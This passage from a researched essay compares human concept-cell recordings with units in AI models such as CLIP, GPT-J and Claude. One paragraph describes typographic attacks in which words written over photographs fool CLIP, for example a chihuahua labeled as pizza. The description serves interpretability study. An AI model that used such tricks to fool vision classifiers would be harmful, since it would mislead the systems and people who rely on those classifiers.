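$$d_0 = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_{\beta/2})^2}{\min(n_1, n_2)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of declaring equivalence when the true difference is as large as the margin, $\beta$ is the risk of failing to declare it when there is no difference, and $z_p$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. The team tried several values for these risks. If both are 5%, the margin is 1.3 standard deviations for 15 presentations and 1.6 for ten. A much larger $\beta$ would be hard to reconcile with the results. With a $\beta$ of 20%, for example, about one in five perfectly invariant neurons should have failed the test.

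These margins are wide. If a neuron's average responses to two stories differed by 1.3 standard deviations, an observer could guess the story from a single presentation about three times in four. The equivalence test therefore makes it unlikely that many strongly responding neurons switch off in one of the stories, but it does not rule out moderate changes in response strength. The formula also widens the margin when there are fewer presentations, so the margin reflects what the experiment could detect. The result would be easier to interpret if the margin were based on how large a difference would matter.

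### When the question changes

The waterfall and the Christmas setting in these stories are background details that don't require the patient to think about Jackie Chan differently. Other contexts change what a person does with a concept. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, give the example of judging a melon's price in a supermarket and its taste at home. Their 16 patients read a question such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?", then saw two pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that best answered it. The same four pictures were used with all five questions.

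Of 3,109 units, 597 responded differently to different pictures, and 73 of these (12%) also fired differently depending on the question. One neuron responded only to a picture of a hamburger, and it responded more strongly when the patient was asked when they had last seen a hamburger. In 31 of the 597, the effect of the picture depended on the question. Another neuron fired to a picture of a train only when the patient had to judge which image was brighter.

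The 12% does not necessarily conflict with the one neuron in 33 that Rey and colleagues found. Assuming the neurons are independent, one in 33 is compatible with a true share of up to about 16%. The story study also combined the hippocampus and amygdala, which differed in the question task. There, 21% of picture-selective neurons in the hippocampus varied with the question, compared with 8% in the amygdala.

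Bausch and colleagues describe the other 88% as invariant to context because these neurons showed no significant effect at a threshold of 0.001. That threshold is strict and they ran no equivalence test, so context may modestly affect some of these neurons. Their decoding results are better evidence. A decoder trained on the responses under some questions identified the picture under the remaining questions 99.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. The neurons as a group therefore stayed selective when the question changed, even though some changed the strength of their response.

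The study also helps explain how people can remember context even if most concept cells carry little information about it. The firing of another 127 units varied with the question but did not distinguish between the pictures overall. For example, one fired for any picture when the question was "Older?". Together, the activity of such neurons and concept cells could represent a person in a situation without a separate neuron for each combination. Rey and colleagues propose something similar to explain why brain scans, which average over many neurons, show effects of context in the human hippocampus.

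### When the concept is not on the screen

A different result seems to count against selectivity itself. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) identified 61 concept neurons in an earlier study with the same comparison task, *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*. Each neuron responded to one of four pictures and fired more to questions that named the concept than to other questions. Thirty-three of them also fired to pictures of other things. One neuron that preferred a tie fired to a strawberry if the tie had come just before it. Under the counting method used so far, the response to the strawberry is a false positive.

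Two control conditions suggest otherwise. In one, patients saw the same kind of picture sequence but only had to count red crosses between the pictures, and the response to the strawberry disappeared. In the other, the question named an object and patients compared each picture with that object. If the question named the tie, the neuron fired to both pictures that followed, although neither showed a tie. If the question named something else and the first picture showed the tie, the neuron did not fire to the second picture. The response therefore depended on whether the patient had to compare the current picture with a tie.

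The extra responses came about 400 milliseconds later than responses to the preferred picture. Across the 61 neurons, these responses were clear for questions about meaning but not for the question about brightness, which patients could answer without thinking about what the objects were. The simplest explanation is that the patient saw a strawberry and then thought of the tie. On that reading, the neuron's firing correctly indicated that the concept was in the patient's mind. The experiment can't fully distinguish this explanation from the authors' interpretation that the neurons represent a relation between the two concepts, because patients had to think of both concepts to compare them.

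If a neuron responds later to a second picture than to its original one, the delay suggests that the neuron has not simply become tuned to both. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) discusses an experiment in which patients learned to associate two previously unrelated items. Some neurons that had responded to one item began to respond to the other. In about half of these cases, the new response had no detectable delay compared with the original, which the review interprets as a change in what the neuron is tuned to. If so, a label naming only the original item would no longer be complete.

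Pronouns are an unusually clean test because a word like "he" has the same form whoever it refers to. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024) analysed 307 hippocampal units recorded while patients read pairs of sentences. The first sentence introduced two characters, for example Shrek and Fiona going to a restaurant, and the second used a pronoun, as in "He ordered a drink." Neurons selective for a character's name fired again when the pronoun referred to that character. According to ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains, study finds*, a neuron for Shrek did not respond to "she", or to "he" when Shrek was absent from the first sentence.

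The comparison with "he" in a story without Shrek rules out the word itself as the cause, and the comparison with "she" rules out a response to any pronoun once the story has mentioned Shrek. Dolan (2024), in *Concept cells and pronouns*, reports that patients were more likely to correctly identify who the pronoun meant when the relevant neuron had fired strongly. When "he" could mean either of two male characters, a stronger response to the name "Shrek" predicted that the patient would later pick Shrek. The sentences were simple, and gender alone was usually enough to identify the character, so the result may not extend to pronouns that require more inference.

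However, neurons' firing does not perfectly track what a person is thinking about at each moment. In her 2025 thesis, *Small neurons, big concepts*, Dijksterhuis reports that neurons in the medial temporal lobe keep firing both for items a patient currently needs and for items held in mind for later.

### Neurons whose role depends on the task or episode

In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) recorded the same neurons during two very different tasks. Five patients first watched pictures and pressed a key whenever one repeated. They then played a video game in which they walked around a virtual beach, opened four treasure chests per round and remembered where each item had been.

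Of the 69 neurons that responded to pictures of objects in the first task, 17 also varied with the order of the chests in the game, compared with about nine expected by chance. In the version with faces, 18 of 102 did, which is about the number expected by chance. The evidence for a change of role therefore comes from only one of the two versions, and it concerns neurons that responded to pictures in general. The study did not test whether a neuron selective for one person in the first task would still respond to that person in the game, so it does not contradict the story experiment. It does show that a label based on one task may leave out something the neuron does in another.

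*Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (Kolibius, Roux and colleagues, 2023) more directly challenges the idea that concept cells are the basis of memory. In the first experiment, patients saw an animal together with two other pictures, each of a famous face or a place, and imagined a story linking them. Later they saw the animal again and tried to recall the other two pictures. The team looked for neurons that fired unusually strongly both when a patient formed a particular memory and when they recalled it. They found 136 among 585 hippocampal neurons, and 117 of the 136 did so for only one episode. In a second experiment with simpler episodes, they found 38 among 216.

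These shares overstate how common such neurons are. The team tested each neuron on many episodes without correcting for the number of tests, so some would qualify by chance. Even so, a comparison with shuffled data showed that the totals exceeded chance. The link with successful memory is also uncertain, because the researchers found no significant difference between remembered and forgotten episodes once they allowed for the smaller number of forgotten ones.

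Kolibius and colleagues tried to exclude concept cells. In the second experiment, they showed every picture six more times after the memory task and discarded episodes in which a neuron responded to one of the pictures. Each picture also belonged to only one episode, so the study could not test whether a concept cell's response changes when the same person appears in a new story. The study is evidence that the hippocampus contains other neurons that respond to whole episodes, which is compatible with concept cells being context-independent.

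It is harder to reconcile with the 704 other neurons in the story experiment. None of them distinguished between the stories during learning. Of the 532 that the team could also analyse during recall, only three did, fewer than expected by chance. The experiment had only four stories, compared with about 20 episodes per block in the first memory experiment, so it had fewer chances to find a neuron tied to a particular story. It also counted spikes only around the time the person's picture appeared or the patient said the name, while Kolibius and colleagues averaged over the whole episode. But Kolibius and colleagues' patients learned and recalled each episode only once, and Rey and colleagues question how reliable such responses would be over time. Recording responses to the same episodes repeatedly, with each person appearing in several episodes, would help settle the disagreement.

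### What a context test must hold fixed

To test whether context changes a response, researchers should keep the picture or name the same and change only what surrounds it. They should also keep the task the same, because a new question can change how closely a patient attends to the concept. They should test the effect of the task separately, as in the comparison experiments. The recording must follow the same neuron throughout. Rey and colleagues checked this by showing the pictures on their own before and after the stories, and 31 of the 33 neurons again responded to the same person or place.

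The hardest thing to control is whether the patient is thinking of the concept. A story about someone else is a fair control only if nothing in it makes the patient think of the person the neuron responds to. As with the photographs of Aniston and Brad Pitt, researchers need to determine whether the concept is present without looking at the firing. Here, they need to use the task and the patient's answers. The same problem arises when testing a language model's features on text, since a passage can be about a political leader and refer to her only as "she".

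## How much the human recordings prove about single neurons

The recordings give good evidence that some neurons respond to the same person across different pictures, names and stories. They give weaker evidence that those neurons respond only to that person, because a patient can look at only a small fraction of the people, places and things they know during a recording. Neuroscientists were arguing about whether single neurons stand for single concepts decades before anyone recorded the Jennifer Aniston neuron.

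### Gnostic units and grandmother cells

In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, and neurons at later stages that respond to combinations of features. In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski reasoned from these findings that if each stage combines the output of the one before, the last stage should contain neurons that respond to a whole face, hand or object. He called them gnostic units, from the Greek for knowledge. Two years later, Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT a story about a fictional surgeon who removes the several thousand neurons that represent a patient's mother, then turns to the neurons that represent grandmothers. "Grandmother cell" became the usual name for a neuron that responds to only one concept.

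Konorski and Lettvin both assumed that many neurons would represent each concept. Critics often attacked a more extreme version with exactly one neuron per concept, which arithmetic rules out. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), analysed sessions with an average of 42 recorded units and 88 pictures. If each picture activated only one neuron in a billion, researchers would find such a neuron in about one session out of 270,000. The actual sessions averaged about eight responsive units each.

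The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended a more moderate version in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). In the definition that Roy quotes, each neuron in a localist code codes for one familiar thing, contributes directly to the representation of nothing else, and can be interpreted on its own. Many neurons may code for the same thing. Psychologists had long built models with one unit per word or object, which others had dismissed as biologically impossible. Bowers argued that recordings of highly selective neurons are compatible with these models, and that a neuron's response to a second stimulus does not refute localist coding. In a localist model of reading, for example, the unit for "dog" becomes somewhat active when the input is "hog", but it still represents only "dog".

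Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, replied that Bowers had taken too narrow a view of distributed coding. In a distributed code, a pattern across many neurons represents each thing, and some such codes include very selective neurons. Finding selective neurons therefore does not favour the localist view. They also argued that a localist theory has to specify which things have their own neurons, and that nobody had done so. A patient might have neurons for Jennifer Aniston, for the character she plays in the series *Friends*, for the series itself, or for all three.

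In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) objected to choosing between grandmother cells, localist codes and distributed codes. They placed all three on one continuum and proposed measuring where a brain area lies on it. Their measure, sparseness, is the share of stimuli to which a neuron responds, and a lower share means a sparser code. *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), a history of the grandmother cell idea, adds that showing such cells are possible is too weak a reason to believe in them.

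Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a grandmother cell. Roy, who believes that grandmother cells are widespread, includes neurons that respond to a whole category, such as animals or faces, because a category is also a concept. By that definition, a neuron that responds to everyone in *Friends* is as much a grandmother cell as one that responds only to Aniston. This makes the claim that grandmother cells are widespread easier to support, but calling a neuron a grandmother cell no longer implies that it identifies an individual.

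### What the lack of other responses shows

Suppose a neuron responds to a share $p$ of all the concepts a patient knows, and researchers show $n$ of these concepts chosen at random. The probability that the neuron responds to none of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

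The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies the bound to a neuron that responded to one person and to none of the other concepts. The last column assumes that the patient can recognise 10,000 things, the lower of two figures that Waydo and colleagues use.

| Other concepts shown | 3/n | Exact bound | Concepts that could still drive the neuron |
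|---|---|---|---|
| 13, as in a typical testing session in 2005 | 23% | 21% | about 2,100 |
| 90, as in a typical screening | 3.3% | 3.3% | about 330 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 10 |

A neuron that ignores 90 other concepts is therefore very selective compared with most neurons in the visual system, but it could still respond to hundreds of things. Showing 3,000 concepts is impractical because a screening with about 100 pictures takes half an hour. At that rate, 3,000 would take 15 hours, and researchers may lose the neuron's signal within that time.

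The testing session with the Aniston neuron included 80 pictures that did not show her alone, but $n$ should be less than 80. These pictures showed only about 13 other people and objects, and the neuron's responses to several pictures of one person are not independent. In the 2020 recordings by Rey and colleagues, a unit that responded to one picture of someone had a 78% chance of responding to another picture of that person. If a neuron does not respond to one photograph of Bill Clinton, its failure to respond to five more adds little information about how many other people it responds to.

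Showing more pictures of each concept reduces the risk of overlooking one. If the neuron fails to respond to 22% of pictures of people who are among its concepts, a screening with one picture per concept will miss some responses. Allowing for this raises the bound for 90 concepts from 3.3% to 4.2%.

The formula also assumes a random sample of concepts, but researchers choose celebrities, landmarks and the patient's relatives. Magyar and Collins (2014) point out in *Two-population model for MTL neurons* that a neuron might respond often to musical tunes but almost never to famous people. The bound therefore applies only to the kinds of concept screened.

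Screening is more likely to find less selective neurons. A neuron driven by 100 out of 10,000 concepts has about a 60% chance of responding to at least one of 90 pictures, while the chance for a neuron driven by a single concept is below 1%. Researchers would therefore rarely find true grandmother cells even if the brain contained many of them.

### How many concepts drive one neuron

Pooling data from many neurons gives a better estimate of the share of stimuli a neuron responds to than the bound for any one neuron. Waydo and colleagues used 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. They assumed that all neurons respond to the same share of stimuli. For each session, they calculated how probable each possible share was, given the number of pictures that had produced a response, and then they averaged the results across sessions.

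Their best estimate was that a neuron responds to 0.54% of stimuli, with a 95% probability that the true value is below 1.4%. Assuming that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them, so the code is sparse but far from one concept per neuron. A typical picture would activate about five million neurons.

Lowering the response threshold from five to three standard deviations raised the estimate to 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues regard their figure as an upper limit, partly because they showed familiar things, which elicit more responses, and partly because they could not count neurons that stayed silent. An electrode can have more than 100 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify between one and five. The figure could also be too low if some of the recorded neurons have nothing to do with recognising objects. Leaving out half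 of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%.

The assumption that all neurons are equally selective is harder to defend. If every neuron responded to 0.54% of stimuli, about 16 of the 42 units in an average session should have responded to at least one picture. Only about eight did, and they responded to more pictures each than the model predicted. Magyar and Collins found that a single value for all neurons fits newer data extremely badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two groups fits well, with 7% of neurons responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to only about 0.1%. It fits less well for the parahippocampal cortex.

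On these figures, a hippocampal neuron that responds to exactly one of 100 pictures has about a six in seven chance of belonging to the very selective group. A neuron in that group would respond to roughly 10 to 30 out of 10,000 to 30,000 objects. This gives some support for calling the recorded neuron a "Jennifer Aniston neuron", though the figure is an average for the group and not a measurement of that neuron.

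Even the number of objects is uncertain. Magyar and Collins suggest that people store hundreds of thousands or millions of concepts if individual memories count. They also note that one picture may activate several concepts at once, since a photograph of Aniston can bring to mind a series, an episode and a co-star. They therefore write

$$\text{share of stimuli} = \frac{\text{concepts active at once} \times \text{concepts per neuron}}{\text{all stored concepts}}.$$

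With a million stored concepts and a share of 0.06%, an estimate they also use for the larger group, the number of concepts per neuron multiplied by the number active at a time is 600. There could be 600 concepts per neuron with one active at a time, or 30 with 20 active at a time. Counting responses cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Responses to related people and places

When a concept cell responds to a second concept, the two often have an obvious connection. The Aniston neuron responded the next day to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and the Luke Skywalker neuron also responded to Yoda. But connections are easy to find after the fact. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such pairs are more closely related than expected by chance.

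In 24 sessions, patients rated how strongly they associated 10 to 15 of the pictures with one another. For 99 sessions, the team estimated association from web searches by comparing the number of pages that mentioned both names with the number that mentioned each name. With either measure, pairs of pictures that activated the same neuron were more closely associated than pairs in which only one picture did. One hippocampal neuron responded to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient associated with one of those relatives. It did not respond to another relative in the set.

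If a neuron responds to one person, such as Bill Clinton, the probability that it also responds to a closely associated person, such as Hillary Clinton, is about 4%. For unrelated people it is below 1%. This is strong evidence that most of these neurons do not simply respond to a topic such as the Clinton presidency.

But a neuron that is unlikely to respond to any one unrelated concept can still respond to many of them. Suppose a patient knows 50 things closely associated with Aniston and 10,000 unrelated to her, and the probability of a response to each unrelated thing is 0.5%. The average neuron that responds to Aniston would then respond to two of the associated things and 50 of the unrelated ones. This average may be misleading, because a few broadly responsive neurons could account for many of the unrelated responses. Still, De Falco's result shows only that association makes a shared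 response more likely, not that everything a neuron responds to is related.

Rey and colleagues compared the strength of responses to different people and things in 37 neurons that responded to more than one picture. Strength differed significantly in only 14% of 208 pairs of different people or things, compared with 20% of pairs of pictures of the same person. This is a problem for Bowers's defence, because a neuron that represented only Aniston and became partly active for Kudrow, as the "dog" unit does for "hog", should usually respond more weakly to Kudrow. The comparison included only pictures that passed the response threshold, so it left out the weakest responses. But in the recordings with names and pictures, most stimuli that did not pass left the neuron at its resting rate.

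### Neurons that gain a response

The associations in De Falco's study had formed over years. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (2015), Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried created new ones during the recording. After a screening, they chose pairs of a person and a landmark in which a neuron responded to only one of the two. They then pasted the person into a picture of the landmark. Patients saw these combined pictures, saw the person and the landmark separately again, and had to remember which person had appeared at which landmark.

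One hippocampal neuron responded to a member of the patient's family but not to the Eiffel Tower. After the patient had seen the relative at the Eiffel Tower once, the neuron's response to the tower alone rose from 3.6 to 7.6 spikes per second, while its average response to other landmarks did not rise. Of 51 units that responded to a picture before learning, 21 (41%) gained a response to the paired item, compared with two or three expected by chance. Among the 562 units that had responded to nothing, the number that gained a response was no higher than expected by chance. The new association therefore seems to have widened the tuning of neurons that already responded to one of the two items.

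It is unclear how long the change lasts, because the experiment took less than half an hour. De Falco and colleagues contrast the 41% with their own 4% for long-standing associations and suggest that only a small share of the new responses last. Ison's team counted a response if it differed from baseline at the 5% significance level, while De Falco's team also required it to be five standard deviations above baseline. Some of the gap may therefore come from this stricter definition.

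### A person, a topic or an association

Before learning, "family member" was a reasonable label for the neuron in Ison's example, but afterwards there are several ways to describe it. The patient may see the tower and think of the relative, in which case the old label is still correct. A delayed response supports this reading, and eight of the 21 units responded later to the paired item than to the original one. The other 13 showed no significant delay, and Ison's team interprets them as now responding directly to both items. De Falco's team similarly found that responses to associated pictures came at about 250 milliseconds, earlier than the 410 milliseconds an older study had found for recalled images.

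The neuron might instead represent a topic. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, suggest that the Aniston neuron probably responded to *Friends*. This would explain the response to Kudrow, and perhaps also the lack of response to Aniston with Brad Pitt, since a picture of the couple concerns her marriage. Showing the other four main actors, the title of the series and the set would test this, because a topic neuron should respond to most of them. Without that test, *Friends* is an interpretation fitted to two responses. The neuron might not respond to the rest of the cast, just as De Falco's neuron responded to some relatives but not others.

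Magyar and Collins raise the possibility that the neuron represents a particular memory in which Aniston appears, such as an episode of the series. Ison's neuron responded to the relative before the patient saw the combined picture, so it could not have been representing a memory of the relative at the Eiffel Tower at that point. It could, however, have represented an older memory of the relative.

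Ison, De Falco and their colleagues instead think that a group of neurons represents each concept, and that the groups for associated concepts share some members. On this account, a neuron that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow belongs to both groups, and neither "Aniston" nor "Friends" describes it correctly. The account fits the small overlap and the speed of learning. If it is right, Plaut and McClelland are also partly right, because what such a neuron's activity means depends on which other neurons are active at the same time. Someone who recorded only this neuron could not tell which of the two actresses the patient was looking at.

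### Neurons that respond to a type of face

All of these descriptions assume that the neuron responds to who someone is. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, argue that some neurons in the same brain areas respond to what a face looks like. The two sides of this disagreement share some researchers, since De Falco and Rey co-wrote the paper.

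The team showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. They also fed the photographs to an artificial neural network trained to recognise faces, and used its internal activity to place them on a two-dimensional map where faces that look alike are close together. The network had no information about the celebrities' careers or relationships, so two co-stars would be neighbours only if they looked similar. For each neuron, the researchers marked on the map how strongly it had fired to each face. They shuffled the responses 1,000 times to find regions where the real firing was higher than chance would produce.

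Of 1,577 sufficiently active neurons, 155 responded selectively to one or more celebrities, and 102 of these responded to several. For 42 of the 102, all the celebrities that the neuron responded to fell within a single region of the map. Faces in a region shared a combination of features such as skin tone, eye shape and lip thickness. Across four experiments with 3,581 neurons, Cao and colleagues report that a neuron's region also predicted its response to new faces. They see these neurons as an intermediate step between neurons in visual areas, which respond to facial features, and neurons that respond to one individual.

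The criteria for including a neuron were looser than in the concept cell studies. About 79 of the 1,577 neurons would have passed the first statistical test by chance. A celebrity counted as one of a neuron's preferred people if the response was two standard deviations above its average for all celebrities, whereas the 2005 study required five standard deviations above the baseline. The two lines of research may therefore describe partly different neurons. *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, found region-coding neurons in two other tasks, at 8% and 10% of the neurons tested. About 5% would be expected by chance, so the effect in those tasks is real but modest.

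The accounts make different predictions about a neuron that responds to several photographs of Aniston:

| New stimulus | Neuron for the person | Neuron for *Friends* | Neuron for a region of face space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her written name | responds | responds | no response |
| A stranger who looks like her, recognised as a stranger | no response | no response | responds |
| A co-star who looks very different | usually no response | responds | no response |
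| Aniston in a mask, when the patient knows it is her | responds | probably responds | no response |

A written name has no position on a map of faces, so neurons that pass the name test, such as 86 of the 314 selective units in the 2026 Bonn study, do not respond only to a region of face space. The name may still make the patient picture the face, and this mental image may activate the neuron. The name test does not rule out the face-space account for the other 228 units. Many of them may respond to a particular person but fail the test because the name is a weaker stimulus, while some may respond to a type of face. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* (2025) describes the corresponding map that the account would need for pictures of landmarks or objects.

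Lookalikes offer a complementary test because they are different people with a similar appearance. Kubska and Kamiński describe an experiment with ambiguous blends of two famous faces. A neuron that responded to Whoopi Goldberg but not to Bob Marley fired strongly when the patient recognised a blend as Goldberg, but not when the patient recognised it as Marley. A blend has the same position in face space whoever the patient thinks it shows, so tuning to a region of that space cannot explain the difference. A response to a lookalike therefore supports the face-space account only if the patient did not mistake the lookalike for the original person. One patient made a similar mistake with buildings, taking the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House.

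The face-space account also casts doubt on some of the evidence for associations. Aniston and Kudrow are both blonde women of about the same age, so a neuron could respond to both because they look alike. De Falco and colleagues checked for visual similarity by comparing the pixels of small greyscale images. But photographs of similar faces can differ greatly in their pixels if the lighting or pose is different, so this check could easily miss the kind of resemblance that Cao's network measures. Pairs of a person and a place are much harder to explain this way. De Falco's team found that these pairs were also more closely associated than expected by chance, at least for single neurons, and all of Ison's pairs combined a person or animal with a landmark.

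Cao and colleagues compared the two kinds of similarity directly by asking people how strongly they associated the celebrities with one another. The team sorted 62 of the neurons that responded to several people. Sixteen grouped people by appearance alone, six by association alone, 21 by both and 19 by neither. Photographs of these celebrities cannot show which similarity matters for the 21, but testing the same neurons with the celebrities' names could.

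## Image and text tests on vision-language models

Unlike a neuron recorded in a hospital, a unit in an AI model stays available, so researchers can test it with millions of images and return to it years later. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) took advantage of this to look for the artificial counterpart of a concept cell, using the same mix of photographs, drawings and written words as the human recordings.

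### The Spider-Man unit in CLIP

They studied CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had released two months earlier. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training on images and captions from the internet pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of written descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories.

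Goh's team looked at units in a late layer of the image encoder. Unit 244 responded to Spider-Man, and the team compared it with the Halle Berry neuron and with a person detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier.

| | Halle Berry neuron | CLIP unit 244 | Inception v1 unit 483 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Berry, including in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | people's faces |
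| Drawings | sketches of Berry | Spider-Man comics, spider-themed icons | no significant response to drawn faces |
| Pictures of words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and some other words | no significant response |

Unit 244 generalises across forms much better than the Inception unit, but it is less selective than the Halle Berry neuron appeared to be, because it responds to the animal as well as the character. If the unit is labelled "Spider-Man", its response to a photograph of a garden spider is a false positive. The comparison also rests on examples, without a hit rate or false-positive rate for the unit. Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into such units. They preferred to think of them as topic detectors that respond most to one subject and less to related ones.

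Units like this were common. In a sample of 50 from the same layer, the team judged 76% interpretable and found that another 18% responded to several subjects that were each interpretable. However, some concepts seemed to have no unit of their own. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, CLIP could often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the team found no "San Francisco" unit. The model may represent the city with a combination of many units, so failing to find a unit for a concept does not show that the model lacks the concept.

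### What activates a unit at each level

The inputs that activate a unit most may misrepresent what it usually responds to. Goh's team therefore divided a unit's whole range of activation into equal steps, from the most negative to the most positive, and sampled a fixed number of images from each step. Someone who could not see the activations then sorted the images into categories by hand. The team used these labels to estimate how likely an image is to belong to a category, given how strongly it activates the unit.

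One unit responded to Donald Trump. In a sorted set of about 650 images, over 90% of those that activated the unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero concerned Trump. At lower levels, the unit also responded to people close to him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. A label based on the strongest responses would therefore be too narrow for the weaker ones.

The difference was larger for a unit that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its highest activations came from flags, country names and other clear signs of a country. Medium activations were far more common, and most came from pictures of people of African descent. Someone labelling the unit from its top images would call it "Ghana" or "East Africa", but most of its activity would be a response to people's appearance.

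As with SAE features, sorting inputs by activation reveals a unit's false positives but few of its misses. In a second analysis, the team started from the concept instead. They searched the web for photographs of named politicians and other public figures giving speeches, then measured the unit's median activation for each person. Web searches tend to return clear, typical photographs, so even this analysis probably underestimates the miss rate.

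### Words inside pictures

Unit 244 is in CLIP's image encoder, so it doesn't receive captions. Those go through the text encoder, which has its own units, and CLIP compares only the finished embeddings from the two encoders. The "text" that activated unit 244 was a picture of a word, which the image encoder had learned to recognize.

As in the hospital test with written names, a shared visual feature cannot explain why the unit responds to both the word and the character. But the test only changes the form of the input within one modality. Goh and colleagues suggest that agreement between CLIP's two encoders would be more like a person recognising a spoken name. They found this agreement less interesting because CLIP's training directly rewards it.

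A unit may also respond to a written word's spelling rather than its meaning. Goh's team found one unit that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share little except their first letters. A unit that combined a detector for pictures of spiders with a detector for the letters of "spider" would pass a test that used only those pictures and that word. Testing related words with different spellings, and unrelated words with similar spellings, would distinguish a response to meaning from a response to spelling.

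CLIP's ability to read also made it easy to fool with written words. The team wrote a word eight times across each of 1,000 photographs, covering about 7–8% of the pixels, and ran a simple classifier on CLIP's activity. The classifier labeled 95% of the photographs as waste containers when the word was "trash", 62% as great white sharks when it was "shark", and 46% as Siamese cats when it was "meow". A photograph of a chihuahua covered with the word "pizza" received an 84% probability of being a pizza.

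These errors do not necessarily mean that the units responded wrongly. OpenAI describes a finance unit that responded to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. CLIP classified a picture of a dog as a piggy bank when dollar signs were written over it. If the unit represents finance, it responded correctly to the dollar signs, and the error came later, when the classifier treated a sign of finance as evidence of a piggy bank. The same response was a false positive if the unit's label is "piggy bank".

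The errors show that CLIP does not reliably distinguish a picture of a thing from its written name. In human neurons, the timing of responses partly reveals whether a person is seeing the thing or reading its name. The attacks also give some evidence that CLIP uses its text-sensitive units, but they cannot show what any single unit contributes, because the added words change the activity of many units at once.

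### Image responses in a language model trained on text

CLIP was trained on images and captions together, so its training favored links between them. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on text could also contain units that respond to images. They used GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, and BEIT, an image encoder trained without language. A single linear layer converted BEIT's output for each of an image's 196 patches into an input for GPT-J. Only this layer was trained on images with captions.

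To find units that mattered for a caption, the team computed a score for each unit $k$:

$$g_k = Z_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial Z_k}$$

Here $Z_k$ is the unit's output and $y$ is the model's score for a word in the caption, such as "horse". The derivative measures how much the word's score would change if the unit's output changed slightly. A unit therefore scores highly if it is active on the image and raises that word's score. The team then used each unit's outgoing weights to find which words it promotes. Unit 2019 in layer 14, for example, was active on the parts of pictures that showed horses, and it promoted "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

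The translation from images into words seems to happen inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer. The team found the words closest to the layer's output and scored them on a standard measure of how well text matches an image. These words scored 19.2, the same as words chosen with random inputs. The words that the units promoted scored 23.4, close to the 23.6 for the model's captions but only modestly above the 21.7 they scored when paired with the wrong images.

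When the team switched off the 6,400 units with the highest scores for an image, the probability of the chosen caption word fell by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers had little effect. This is good evidence that the selected units help produce the caption, but the team had selected them for their estimated effect on that word. The units were also switched off as a group, so the experiment does not show that any one of them represents the concept.

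Schwettmann and colleagues call these units multimodal because images activate them and they promote words in the model's output. Showing that the horse unit tracks horses in both modalities would also require giving GPT-J text and measuring whether the unit responds to sentences about horses but not to other sentences.

Templeton and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2024. One feature of their SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet activated on both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and photographs of it. The team had trained the SAE only on text, so it could not have learned the connection from pictures. Text-only training may also have made this result more likely, since an SAE trained without images has no separate image features that could activate instead. The team reported example photographs rather than a hit rate, so it is unclear how often the feature fails to activate on images of the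 bridge.

### The modality split

When researchers trained SAEs on both images and text, most features failed the image-text test. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the embeddings of four models, including CLIP. For each feature they calculated

$$\text{modality score} = \frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images} + \text{average activation on text}}.$$

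A score near 1 means only images activate the feature, and a score near 0 means only text does. In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Giving more weight to features with higher average activation made the pattern even clearer. A surfboard in a photograph and the word "surfboard" in its caption therefore tended to activate different features, even though the model had learned to place the photograph and the caption close together. Later researchers call this the modality split.

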